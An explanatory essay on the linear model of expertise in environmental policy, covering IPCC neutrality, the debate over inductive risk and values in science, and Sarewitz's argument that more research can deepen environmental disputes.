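# The linear model of expertise and its critics in environmental policy

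## What the linear model of expertise says and where it came from

The linear model of expertise is the view that scientists should first establish the facts, and that once the facts are certain enough, sound policy follows from them. On this view, a government that cannot settle a dispute over a pesticide or a warming climate mostly needs better science. Critics gave the model its name. Many of them work in science studies (also called STS), which examines how people make and use scientific knowledge, and they have drawn much of their evidence from environmental disputes. They do not all object to the same part of the model, so it helps to divide it into four claims.

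1. Scientists can establish the facts of a problem apart from anyone's values.
2. More research reduces uncertainty about those facts.
3. As uncertainty falls, political disagreement narrows.
4. Once people agree on the facts, the facts point to a policy.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may think that toxicologists can measure what a chemical does to rats without relying on their political views (claim 1) but deny that the measurement tells a minister whether to ban it (claim 4). If research narrowed the error bars on a forecast but the parties still disagreed about who should pay, claim 2 would hold and claim 3 would not. On a weak reading of claim 4, which hardly anyone disputes, facts rule out some policies. On a strong reading, they determine which policy is right.

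Critics often move between two versions of the model. In *Beyond consensus*, van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010) first describe it as a two-step procedure in which scientists deliver the facts and policy-makers then sort out values and preferences. A few lines later they say it assumes that scientific facts determine the correct policy, which would leave nothing to sort out in the second step. The first, more modest version is attractive because experts answer to their colleagues for the facts and politicians answer to voters for the choices. Philosophers have defended that division at length.

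### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and framing

Claim 2 depends on what "uncertainty" means. A coastal town, for example, has to decide how high to build a sea wall. An engineer can use a century of tide readings to estimate how often a storm surge will top two metres. This is *risk*, because the possible outcomes are known and the evidence supports a probability for each. Over the next hundred years, though, the answer depends on how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica slide into the sea. The town knows what might happen, but nobody can give a trustworthy probability for it, which is *uncertainty* in the narrow sense. The town may also face *ignorance*, where a process in the ice that nobody has thought to model leads to an outcome nobody has considered.

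*Framing* is the choice of what to treat as the problem, and so of which facts and experts count. The town could ask whether the sea is rising and whether people are the cause, which is a question for climate scientists. Or it could ask what would wreck the town and what it can afford to guard against. That question also needs engineers, insurers and residents, and they can start on it before the climate scientists have finished. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, report Chris Russill's argument that scientists in the 1980s fought over this choice, with detecting a global trend winning out over managing local risks.

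The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also faced one of its harder decisions over sea level. Before its 2007 report, new model results had suggested a much faster rise by 2100. The methods were new and the report's authors could not agree on the results, so they left them out of the headline figures, which were therefore lower. Pearce and Mahony ask whether people planning coastal cities might have preferred to hear about the bad case, however improbable or disputed.

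A believer in claim 2 can reply that we should wait and fund more glaciology. Van der Sluijs and colleagues say the model treats uncertainty as a temporary shortage of knowledge, to be measured and then reduced. They object that some uncertainties are hard to measure reliably, and that further research often makes a problem look more complicated. Ignorance is a problem for the model because a study that discovers a new way for ice to collapse adds to knowledge but may well widen the range of forecasts.

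### The other linear model

Much writing about "the linear model" concerns the linear model of innovation, not the linear model of expertise. Nesta's *The “Smartest Guys in the Room” theory of innovation policy* describes it as the assumption that innovation mostly consists of doing clever science and then commercialising it. Writers usually trace it to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report to the president by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research. Bush argued that basic research, done without thought of practical ends, builds up a stock of knowledge on which medicine, industry and defence later draw. He concluded that government should pay for it and leave scientists free to choose their topics. The sequence from basic research through applied research to development comes more from later economists and statisticians than from Bush.

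A person could easily believe the linear model of innovation, which is about where products come from, and doubt the linear model of expertise, which is about where decisions come from. The bargain over science funding joined the two. If public money for science eventually yields benefits, and better decisions are among them, then a research programme is also a way of dealing with a political problem. Legislators facing environmental disputes found this convenient. In 1980, the United States Congress responded to the dispute over acid rain with a ten-year research programme. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. treated the two as uses of a single linear model, one as a general account of how science benefits society and the other as a rule that agreement on the science must come before political agreement.

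### Speaking truth to power

Critics often call the model "speaking truth to power", a picture of the expert as an independent voice who tells rulers the facts they must act on. The phrase had a religious and moral meaning before it was applied to experts. In 1955 the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief and peace organisation, published *Speak Truth to Power*, a pamphlet that urged the United States to adopt non-violence during the Cold War. The writers used "power" to mean high officials, the American public and the idea of power itself.

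Don K. Price, a political scientist at Harvard, brought the words "truth" and "power" into the study of science. In *The Scientific Estate* (1965), he described a spectrum from truth, which now meant scientific truth, to power. Scientists were at the truth end and politicians at the power end, with professionals (such as engineers and physicians) and administrators in between. Groups closer to truth had a stronger claim to govern themselves, while those closer to power had to answer more to the public. Because the two middle groups mix facts with purposes throughout their working lives, Price's spectrum did not describe a one-way flow from science to policy.

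Aaron Wildavsky's *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979) is a book on policy analysis whose title many later writers use as shorthand for the linear model. Wildavsky's own view was more complicated. He treated analysis as a craft in which people adjust what they want to what they can get, and often discover what they want only by trying something. He thought that bargaining, voting and markets frequently do better than an analyst reasoning alone, and that solutions create new problems. He also thought that analysts may hope to have some truth but should not have the power in a democracy. The strong reading of claim 4 is hard to derive from these views.

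### The model in institutions

The clearest official version of claim 1 is in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, published in 1983 by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government. Regulators call it the Red Book after its cover. The committee wanted agencies to keep two tasks conceptually distinct. In *risk assessment*, scientists estimate the risk from a substance by asking whether it causes harm, how the harm varies with dose, and how much of it people are exposed to. In *risk management*, officials decide what to do about the risk, considering costs, the law and public concerns.

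The committee declined to recommend a separate organisation for assessment, and it conceded that assessors must choose between assumptions that the science of the day cannot decide. For instance, tumours in rats at high doses do not establish what happens to people at low ones, so assessors need a rule to fill the gap, and a cautious rule gives a higher estimate of risk. The committee called such choices a matter of policy inside the assessment, which already qualifies claim 1.

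The usual international example of the linear model is the IPCC. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988, and an IPCC press release of March 2026 put its membership at 195 states. Volunteer authors assess published research, and the IPCC does none of its own. The authors are divided into working groups on the physical climate, on impacts and adaptation (adjusting to the changes), and on mitigation (limiting them, chiefly by cutting emissions). Carr and Rubenstein describe the procedure in *Challenges to Authority*. Governments approve an outline and nominate authors. Experts review a first draft, then experts and governments review a second. Finally, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors present to check it against the full report. Because governments have to approve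 the summary's wording, the procedure differs from the linear model, in which independent scientists give facts to policymakers.

The IPCC's principles nonetheless require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". In a February 2010 statement, the panel described its goal as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information (IPCC 2010). Report authors may set out what would follow from various courses of action but may not recommend one.

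Mahony, in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, traces the neutrality rule of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to a dispute between governments. In its first two years, the IPCC debated policy responses as well as science. Several developing countries objected because participants from rich countries far outnumbered theirs, and in 1990 governments gave the drafting of a climate treaty to a separate committee. After that, the IPCC increasingly described itself as a scientific body. The neutrality rule therefore came partly from diplomacy and partly from a theory of knowledge.

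Authors have had trouble keeping to it. For the 2001 report they drew the "burning embers" diagram, whose bars of blurred colour show the warming at which different impacts become serious. They meant to let governments judge what counts as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government replied that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought the diagram placed the danger at too high a level of warming. On the next report, a German reviewer wanted the chapter to engage with the proposed limit of 2 °C, and an American one found the whole thing nearly "theological". Mahony concludes that the boundary is continually negotiated. That seems right as history, but it leaves open whether some of the negotiators were drawing the boundary in the wrong place, as a defender of claim 1 would say.

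### Is the model a straw man?

A common reply to the critics is that nobody believes the linear model. Its opponents named it, it has no canonical text, and scientists who have met ministers know that ministers have to consider budgets and voters. Some critics respond by asserting that the model persists, without giving evidence of what people think. For example, *Carina Keskitalo on undead models of science advice*, from SAPEA, a network of European academies, describes the model as a monster that has been killed a thousand times and still lives. *Whose Views?*, from CIPS, a policy centre in Ottawa, likewise says that scientists and policy-makers both tend to assume the "speaking truth to power" model.

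In 2011 the German social scientist Silke Beck criticised the linear model by examining how the IPCC organised its work. The IPCC took its questions in a fixed order: whether people are changing the climate, by how much, with what impacts, and only then what to do. Adaptation came last and stayed marginal until the 2001 report. Yet a port that floods every winter can raise its quays without knowing what share of the flooding is human-made. Beck argued that tying adaptation to proof of human influence gave people who disagreed about policy a reason to fight over the evidence instead. In her account, this politicised the science and took the choices involved in adapting out of political debate. Pearce and Mahony report a similar worry, that adaptation ends up looking like the cost of failed mitigation. Beck et al. (2014) proposed that expert bodies open their choices of evidence, experts and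 mandate to wider discussion.

The argument explains a good deal, but it relies on inferring a belief from how an organisation was structured. Many climate advocates in the 1990s avoided discussing adaptation because they feared it would weaken the pressure to cut emissions, which is a rival explanation.

*Science for transformative change* (2024), a study based on 2020 interviews with 18 IPCC experts, is the best evidence here of what practitioners think. Two views of the panel were common. Some experts described it as purely scientific, and one said that "we can only prioritize after knowing the facts". Others saw it as a hybrid that takes in political considerations once it makes science useful, and they did not mind this. All 18 endorsed the principle "relevant but not prescriptive" but differed on what it required. Some thought it meant talking about options and avoiding the question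 of who is responsible for emissions. Others thought advice stays neutral if it starts from goals governments have already adopted, such as those of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

One interviewee said that the IPCC's effect is to "take arguments about science off the table" at climate negotiations, which is close to claim 3. The same person praised the panel's special reports for dropping the idea that A leads to B and B to C, and said that the older linear habit had caused a lot of problems. Evidently, people can accept one part of the model while rejecting another. The sample is small, though. About 60 experts were invited, only three of the participants came from the Global South, and asking about boundaries may have prompted interviewees to talk about them.

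In Part V of De Pryck and Hulme's volume on the IPCC (2022), Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist say linear thinking is an important part of how the panel sees itself. They point to a familiar story in which each assessment produced the next political step. In this story, the 1990 report led to the 1992 climate convention, the 1995 report led to the Kyoto Protocol, and so on to Paris. They doubt the story because many things besides knowledge shape a treaty. Mahony, by contrast, argues that the IPCC went beyond "truth to power" from the start. The two accounts can both be true if the panel mixes science and politics in practice but describes itself as more purely scientific, and the interviews give some support to that.

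Politicians may illustrate the linear model better than scientists do. Van der Sluijs and colleagues report that when members of the Dutch parliament asked about uncertainties in climate science, the government would answer that uncertainties existed but that policy rested on the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle. In late 2009, hacked emails between climate scientists were published, an episode known as "Climategate", and soon afterwards errors were found in the IPCC's 2007 report. The government responded by ordering a review of the errors, which van der Sluijs and colleagues interpret as an attempt to restore the linear model. They may be right, but precaution is a reason to act before the facts are certain, so even the standard Dutch answer was only partly linear.

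A 2026 dispute over when the IPCC should publish its next reports can also be read in more than one way. Governments met in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October and failed to agree on a schedule for the sixth time since 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). One camp wants the reports out before a UN review of climate action in 2028. Ministers from 35 countries warned against "divorcing" UN policy from the panel's evidence, according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and others want more time so that scientists from poorer countries can contribute. The length of the dispute suggests that governments think the reports make a difference. They may believe that facts settle policy,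 or only that a new report would strengthen one side in a negotiation.

The straw-man objection therefore succeeds against the strong reading of claim 4, since even the interviewees who thought the IPCC was purely scientific left it to politicians to set priorities. The objection is much weaker against the other three claims, which regulators, IPCC authors and ministers have each held in some form, usually one or two at a time.

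## The case for settling the facts before the values

The linear model is easiest to defend in its modest version, in which experts first report what is likely to happen and how unsure they are, and politicians then decide what to do.

One reason to settle the facts first is democratic. A toxicologist may think that a town should give up its paper mill to have a cleaner river, and on that question she has one vote. If she shades her estimate of the risk to suit her opinion, she has far more influence than her neighbours, who cannot vote her out or even see what she did. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg quoted the political theorist Harold Laski, who held that when experts go beyond fact, they bring in values that have "no special validity".

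There is also an epistemic reason, since wanting something to be true is not evidence for it. Soviet officials backed Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity partly because it suited their politics, and Soviet biology suffered for decades. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, writes that philosophers responded to the "brutal cultural differences" of the 1930s and 1940s by holding that only reason and evidence could justify scientific claims. This is the *value-free ideal*, the view that ethical and political values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a scientific claim. A scientist who accepts this ideal can still study a pesticide because she cares about children's health, and can still refuse to test the pesticide on children.

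Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, presents the ideal as a goal for scientists, who should avoid significant ethical and political judgements "as much as possible" when they make properly scientific choices. A scientist who falls short of this goal does not refute the ideal, any more than a wrongful conviction refutes the ideal of a fair trial. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that anyone who gives up the ideal must also accept some practices that scientists condemn, such as letting a sponsor's interests influence the result. A critic can answer that a sponsor's profits are the wrong values to use, but then somebody has to decide which values are right, which raises the democratic worry again.

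The practical reason to settle the facts first is that opponents need some shared facts in order to bargain. If a farming region and a fishing port accept the same estimate of how much fertiliser reaches the bay, they can negotiate over who pays to reduce it. Otherwise, they have to argue about the estimate as well.

### Questions that scientists can ask but not answer

Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought the usual division between scientific means and political ends was too simple. He argued that many disputes depend on questions of fact that people can state in scientific language but that science cannot answer. He called these questions *trans-scientific*.

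His main example was low-level radiation. In mice, 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of mutation. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by half of one per cent. The size of the effect mattered because American rules at the time allowed groups of people living near a nuclear plant an average of about 170 millirems a year. But to detect so small a rise directly, an experimenter would need about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 per cent. Even then, a null result would not prove the dose harmless, because no finite experiment can.

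Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by combining the known failure rates of the parts, and may arrive at something like one in ten million per reactor per year. They cannot show that they have thought of every way a reactor could fail, which is the problem of ignorance again. Checking the figure directly would require running a thousand reactors for 10,000 years.

Weinberg stretched the term "trans-science" to cover predictions about individuals, such as what Khrushchev would do during the Cuban missile crisis, and priorities within science, such as whether to favour pure or applied work. Setting priorities does not fit his own definition, since he says it concerns what is valuable rather than what is true. Harvey Brooks, in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that scientific institutions could never answer with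 questions they could not answer yet. The distinction matters for claim 2, because waiting for an answer only makes sense if one might come. Scientists may yet be able to answer the question of low-level radiation. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence, which he considered only suggestive, that the effect of X-rays shrinks faster than the dose does, and biologists could pursue that without billions of mice.

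He still wanted to deal with the science first. With the supersonic airliner, for instance, he thought scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. Whether the exhaust would thin the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, and he suggested a formal hearing at which each side could cross-examine the other. Whether to build the aircraft was a matter for politics. The scientist's special duty was to say where the science ended. He thought both sides in the fight over low-level radiation had failed to do this, because neither would admit that the question could not be resolved.

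This version of the model leaves plenty of room for the public. Weinberg thought citizens had a right to join trans-scientific debates, and he suspected that public argument was one reason American reactors had containment shells when Soviet ones did not. He also conceded that people often disagree about where science ends and trans-science begins. This is awkward for the model, since the scientists who would draw the line may have positions to protect. Still, some questions fall clearly on one side or the other. Experts agreed that, without other protections, a boiling-water reactor would suffer a catastrophe if every safety rod failed just as the turbine tripped, but they disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once.

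### When governments listen

An honest report is not much use if ministers ignore it. Peter Haas, a political scientist who studies environmental treaties, has asked when people in power listen to truth. By "truth" he means only what he calls *usable knowledge*, roughly findings that other experts trust, that governments consider fairly produced, and that bear on a decision those governments can make.

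Haas thinks the timing of contact between scientists and officials is crucial. Sundqvist, Gasper and colleagues (2018) describe his model in *One world or two*: scientists should reach a consensus before they connect with policy. If ministers are involved too early, the consensus can look like a political deal. Once scientists agree, staying apart becomes a problem, and institutions have to carry the findings to people who can use them. In *Advanced scholarship*, Haas, Mitchell and Gonçalves (2022) call usable knowledge essential for effective environmental policy. This is a weaker position than claim 4, because knowledge can be essential without being enough.

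Sundqvist and colleagues contrast Haas with Sheila Jasanoff, who found that science advisers gain legitimacy by appearing separate from policy, but that successful advisers in practice negotiate scientific and political conflicts together. The IPCC does not follow Haas's sequence either, because governments help decide a report's scope before its authors start writing. A defender of Haas could fairly reply that nobody has properly tried his sequence on climate change, but could not then count the IPCC's successes as evidence for it.

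### The dispute over inductive risk

All of this depends on claim 1, that scientists can establish facts apart from anyone's values. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. The usual arguments against the claim are that scientists have human biases or choose problems they care about. Rudner found these unconvincing, because a defender of the claim can reply that such biases and choices are not part of the scientific method, and he offered an argument of his own.

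1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Scientists make value judgements as scientists when they decide how much evidence they need to accept a claim. For example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

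Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose a scientist tests a sample of polio vaccine and must say whether the whole lot is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis would suit both. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the same probability that the lot is free of active virus and let each decide. The problem is worse for a law of nature, which people may use in countless decisions with different consequences.

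Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He has a point, since a person can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. But a scientist who advises a government has to write a number down, and must decide when she has checked it enough. Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Hatchwell has since defended the view again in *Individual values and inductive risk*, drawing on theories of rational belief.

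Heather Douglas answered that value choices enter long before anyone reports a probability. Her main case was research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were ambiguous. Classing the ambiguous ones as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a real danger. Researchers also had to choose a level of statistical significance and, like the Red Book's assessors, an assumption about the effects of small doses. The probability a minister receives depends on all of these choices.

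Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replied that scientists can avoid such value judgements by hedging. If they cannot defend an exact figure, they can give a range or, failing that, an order of magnitude. They can also make a finding conditional, for example by reporting the risk from dioxin if small doses are harmless and again if they are not. They hedge each claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not need a probability for everything. His model of good practice was the IPCC's guidance to authors on reporting uncertainty.

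The IPCC's 2007 sea-level figures show both the merit of this method and its limits. The IPCC stated in the table that its range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow, and the range was correct under that condition. But a planner who copied the number without the condition would have built too low a wall if the ice did speed up, so the choice of number could do harm even though the table was accurate.

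In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, Stephen John argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims and so does not escape the problem. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue more generally that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. For instance, with a fixed number of rats, a test that gives fewer false alarms will miss more real effects.

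Hedging can remove many value judgements and expose others, though the critics seem right that it cannot remove them all. A reader who sees risk estimates from two models can at least tell what depends on the choice of model. Rudner himself wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, which is fairly close to what Betz recommends.

### An invented example

If scientists can report a probability that everyone trusts, we can work out when more research would end a dispute. The numbers here are invented.

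Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a harm that would otherwise occur with probability p and cost L. The usual rule, which Jeffrey also used, is to choose the option with the better expected result. By that rule, the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

Party A would pay 10 for the precaution and lose 200 from the harm, so it wants to act when the probability of harm, p, is above 10/200, or 0.05. Party B would pay 60 and lose 100, so it wants to act when p is above 0.6.

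| Probability of harm | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.2 | Act | Do nothing |
| 0.3 | Act | Do nothing |
| 0.4 | Act | Do nothing |
| 0.98 | Act | Act |

If p starts at 0.3, a study that moves it to 0.2 or 0.4 changes neither party's decision. Decision theorists define the *value of information* as how much better someone can expect to do by having it before choosing, so this study is worth nothing to either party. A study that revealed for certain whether the harm was coming would lead both to the same decision, whatever it found. B now does nothing and expects to lose 30. With the study, B would pay 60 in the 30 per cent of cases where the harm was coming and nothing in the rest, an average of 18, so the study is worth 12 to B. By the same reasoning, it is worth 7 to A.

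More science settles this dispute if, and only if, it leads both parties to put p above 0.6 or below 0.05. Between those thresholds they can agree completely about the evidence and still want different policies, so claim 3 fails in that range. A wider gap between the thresholds makes the dispute harder for research to settle. If A feared a loss of 2,000,000 instead of 200, its threshold would be 0.000005, and showing that the risk was lower than that might take something like the 8 billion mice.

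Engineers can sometimes end the dispute without changing p. Weinberg reported that new reactors emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, which largely resolved the argument over those standards. In the example, if a cheaper technology cut B's cost from 60 to 25, B's threshold would fall to 0.25 and B would act at p = 0.3.

The parties can also make a deal. At a shared p of 0.3, A expects to gain 50 from the precaution (60 in avoided losses minus its cost of 10), and B expects to lose 30. If these are sums of money, A could pay B 40 and both would come out ahead. But if B thought p was only 0.05, it would expect to lose 55, which is more than A would pay, so there would be no deal. This supports the practical reason for settling the facts first, since a common estimate can make a settlement possible even when the parties still want different things.

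The example assumes that A and B agree on what the harm is and differ only in how bad it would be for them. If A is worried about losing a river's wild salmon and B about losing income from fishing, there is no single p for scientists to report. A fish farm might protect the income and do nothing for the wild salmon.

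## Sarewitz's argument that more science can deepen a dispute

In a 2000 book chapter, *Science and Environmental Policy*, Daniel Sarewitz argued that many environmental disputes resemble the one over the salmon. The parties have different concerns, and each can find good science about its own. Sarewitz trained as a geologist and then worked for four years for the chairman of the science committee in the US House of Representatives, where members on both sides of an argument could usually produce a respectable expert. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) developed the argument and added most of the cases.

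Sarewitz assumes that scientists find real facts about nature, and he thinks the problem is that they find so many. Many other critics of the linear model start by doubting that scientists can establish facts apart from values.

1. Nature is complex enough to support many valid bodies of fact, so people with opposed values can each put together a sound case. Sarewitz calls this an *excess of objectivity*.
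2. Scientific disciplines carry values with them, so the science a person finds convincing and the outcome that person wants tend to go together.
3. What people call uncertainty is often a lack of coherence between different sciences, and it grows as the political stakes rise.

If all three are right, a government that responds to a dispute by paying for research may give both sides more to argue with. That would undermine claim 2 (research reduces uncertainty) and claim 3 (less uncertainty narrows disagreement), even if the research is excellent.

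Sarewitz used two publications from 2003 to illustrate the beliefs he was attacking. In July, two conservative think-tanks published a book accusing mostly liberal causes of distorting science. In August, Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, released a report accusing the Bush administration of the same thing. Both sides assumed that science would guide policy well if the other side left it alone. Sarewitz asked whether, if everyone politicises science, something about science might make that easy.

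### The Florida vote count

The 2004 paper compares environmental disputes with the American presidential election of 2000. Whoever won Florida would become president, and the first full count there put George W. Bush about 1,800 votes ahead of Al Gore, out of almost six million. The state later certified a margin of 537 votes. More than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show no vote, or votes for more than one candidate.

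Sarewitz asks us to imagine that both parties had handed Florida's disputed 2000 presidential vote count to disinterested experts. The task looks ideal for experts, since it only requires adding up to a whole number. But statisticians would have to estimate the error rates of the voting machines, psychologists would study whether the ballot's layout had misled people, and engineers would examine how the machines punched holes in the cards. The experts would also need a rule for what counts as a vote. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either Bush or Gore could have won, depending on the rule. It is hard to believe that the losing party would have accepted the experts' choice. Instead, lawyers argued the dispute in court, the US Supreme Court stopped the recounts, and the country had a result in 36 days.

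The comparison shows how the answer to a simple question of fact can depend on which rule is chosen. It also shows that people look for errors when a result is close and important, since every election has miscounted ballots and they are usually ignored.

The 2000 election is less convincing as a model for settling environmental disputes. The Court could make Bush president by ruling in his favour, because being president depends on what the proper authorities have declared, but a ruling cannot make a nuclear waste site dry. Elections also have a deadline and are held again four years later, while extinction is permanent. Sarewitz says Americans accepted the result because they had accepted the procedure beforehand, but countries arguing about emissions have no court whose rulings they have all agreed to obey.

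### Climate science as several sciences

In the 2000 chapter, Sarewitz contrasted two ways of studying climate. Geologists reconstruct past climates from ice, sediments and fossils. They can see that the climate has sometimes changed abruptly, but most of the evidence about why is gone. Atmospheric scientists can measure in detail what drives the climate today and build models from those measurements, but their models could not reproduce the abrupt changes. Sarewitz thought it was meaningless to ask which view was more correct, and that it might not be possible to combine them.

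A 1997 dispute shows how this affects policy. Six prominent scientists circulated a statement that "climatic disruption" was under way and that the United States should cut its emissions. Tom Wigley, a climate modeller, objected that "disruption" went far beyond anything the IPCC had said, and that none of the six was an expert in climate data. John Holdren, one of the six, answered that climate change was also a subject for oceanographers, soil scientists, ecologists and energy analysts. Sarewitz thinks both had a point, because a small rise in temperature may not disrupt the climate as a modeller understands it but could change a forest substantially.

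The 2004 paper then examines a familiar argument that cutting emissions will reduce weather damage, because greenhouse gases warm the planet and warming makes extreme weather worse. At the time, people could dispute every step with respectable research. Models suggested that extremes would increase, but weather records for the previous century did not clearly show an increase. Natural hazard researchers found that losses were rising mainly because of where people lived and built. Modellers and hazard researchers had so little contact that modellers used "mitigation" to mean cutting emissions, while hazard researchers used it to mean protecting people from the weather.

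Some of the facts in this supposed excess were later revised, though. In 2000 a US National Academy of Sciences panel examined a conflict between surface thermometers, which showed clear warming since 1979, and satellites and weather balloons, which showed much less warming in the air above. The panel concluded that the surface warming was real and that the air above might actually have warmed more slowly. Sarewitz cited this as a credible fact that people who doubted global warming could use. In 2005 researchers found errors in the satellite and balloon records, including a correction that one team had applied with the wrong sign. In 2006 a US government assessment found no remaining significant discrepancy in the global averages, although some disagreement remained over the tropics.

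He had also cited a study suggesting that young American forests might absorb more carbon than the country's industry and transport emitted, which could support an argument against acting. Later estimates put the absorption at well under half of those emissions.

These cases weaken the first step. One set of measurements of the warming since 1979 was wrong, and more research found the mistake, so there had not been two valid pictures of that warming. However, Sarewitz had written that resolving the satellite discrepancy "would not really solve anything", because people worry about the harm from warming, not the warming itself. He was right about that, since American politicians kept fighting over climate policy after 2006 with other arguments.

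### Whales and maize

The second step of Sarewitz's argument concerns the scientists. Oceanographers at the Scripps Institution in California planned to measure ocean warming by timing sound pulses over long distances, since sound travels faster in warmer water. They promoted the experiment, called Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate, as a way to settle whether the world was warming and how fast. Biologists and environmentalists opposed it because they feared the noise would hurt whales and other marine mammals.

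A National Research Council panel studied the risk and could neither confirm nor rule out that the sound would do harm. The oceanographers interpreted the report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists as support for their opposition. Sarewitz says there was nothing to reconcile, because a better record of ocean temperature would not benefit whales.

He suggests that a scientist's discipline is therefore "a sort of conflict of interest that can never be evaded". This is plausible, though he leaves open which way the influence runs, since people who already care about whales may become whale biologists. The oceanographers also had an ordinary interest in running their own experiment. And nobody knew whether the sound was harmful, so more research on whales might have eased this dispute. If it had proved that the animals ignored the pulses, the biologists would have had much less to object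 to.

The case of Mexican maize is a better test of the second step. In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in *Nature* finding genes from engineered maize in native varieties in the state of Oaxaca, although Mexico had banned the planting of engineered maize. They also claimed that the genes had landed at unpredictable places in the plants' DNA. Most of the strongest critics engineered crops, while most of the supporters were ecologists. Wayne Parrott, who works on the genetic engineering of crops, dismissed the paper because it relied on a preliminary laboratory test. Allison Snow, an ecologist who studies how genes spread between plants, agreed that the work behind the second claim was poor but thought the first claim was well supported.

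Sarewitz argued that the two camps reflected two views of nature. A genetic engineer designs a plant for a purpose and tends to notice the intended benefits. Ecologists tend to notice the unintended effects, because they study what happens once the plant is in a field with everything else. Both camps could honestly say they were defending good science.

Snow then helped to check by co-authoring *Absence of detectable transgenes in local landraces of maize in Oaxaca, Mexico* (Ortiz-García, Ezcurra and colleagues, 2005), a survey that found no engineered genes in seeds from 2003 and 2004. Marris (2005) reports that the sample had more than 150,000 seeds and that few experts had doubted the basic finding of 2001, whatever they thought of the methods. Ohio State University's *Genetically Modified Maize Not Found In Southern Mexico* (2005) reports that the result surprised the researchers.

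This counts against the second step. Snow's training may have made her think the question was worth asking, but it did not determine what she found.

Other plant scientists then pointed out that seeds from the same plant are closely related, so a sample of 150,000 seeds contains less information than 150,000 unrelated seeds would. They calculated that engineered genes might still be present at frequencies of about 1 to 4 per cent. Van Heerwaarden, Perales and colleagues later confirmed engineered genes in three of 23 localities in the region. They also said that the 2001 and 2005 studies were hard to compare because the researchers had sampled and analysed the maize differently.

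That fits the third step fairly well, since the results conflicted partly because the studies used different methods. But researchers can fix such incoherence by using the same methods on the same fields. The later work made it more credible that the genes were present in some places and absent or rare in many others. The seed counts do not show whether a few engineered genes in native maize are a disaster.

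### Uncertainty and political stakes

In the third step, Sarewitz predicts that scientists will sound more certain when little depends on the answer. His example is the village of Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in California. Magnitude 6 earthquakes had struck there about every 22 years since 1857, most recently in 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, expected another before 1993. Seismologists put the probability at 95 per cent, and state and national expert bodies endorsed the forecast.

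No such earthquake came. Sarewitz argued that the 95 per cent figure partly reflected the forecasters' state of mind. Few people lived near Parkfield, so a mistake would do little harm. He thought that if the forecast had been for San Francisco, many more scientists would have examined it and nobody would have sounded so sure.

The earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, just before the October journal issue in which Sarewitz's paper appeared. It had the predicted magnitude, but Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, judged the forecast a failure because the earthquake came 11 years late and differed in character from the one predicted. They also thought that the underlying model rested largely on selected data. According to CISN, a Californian earthquake monitoring network, the fault broke in the opposite direction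 from the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, and without the foreshocks that had preceded those of 1934 and 1966.

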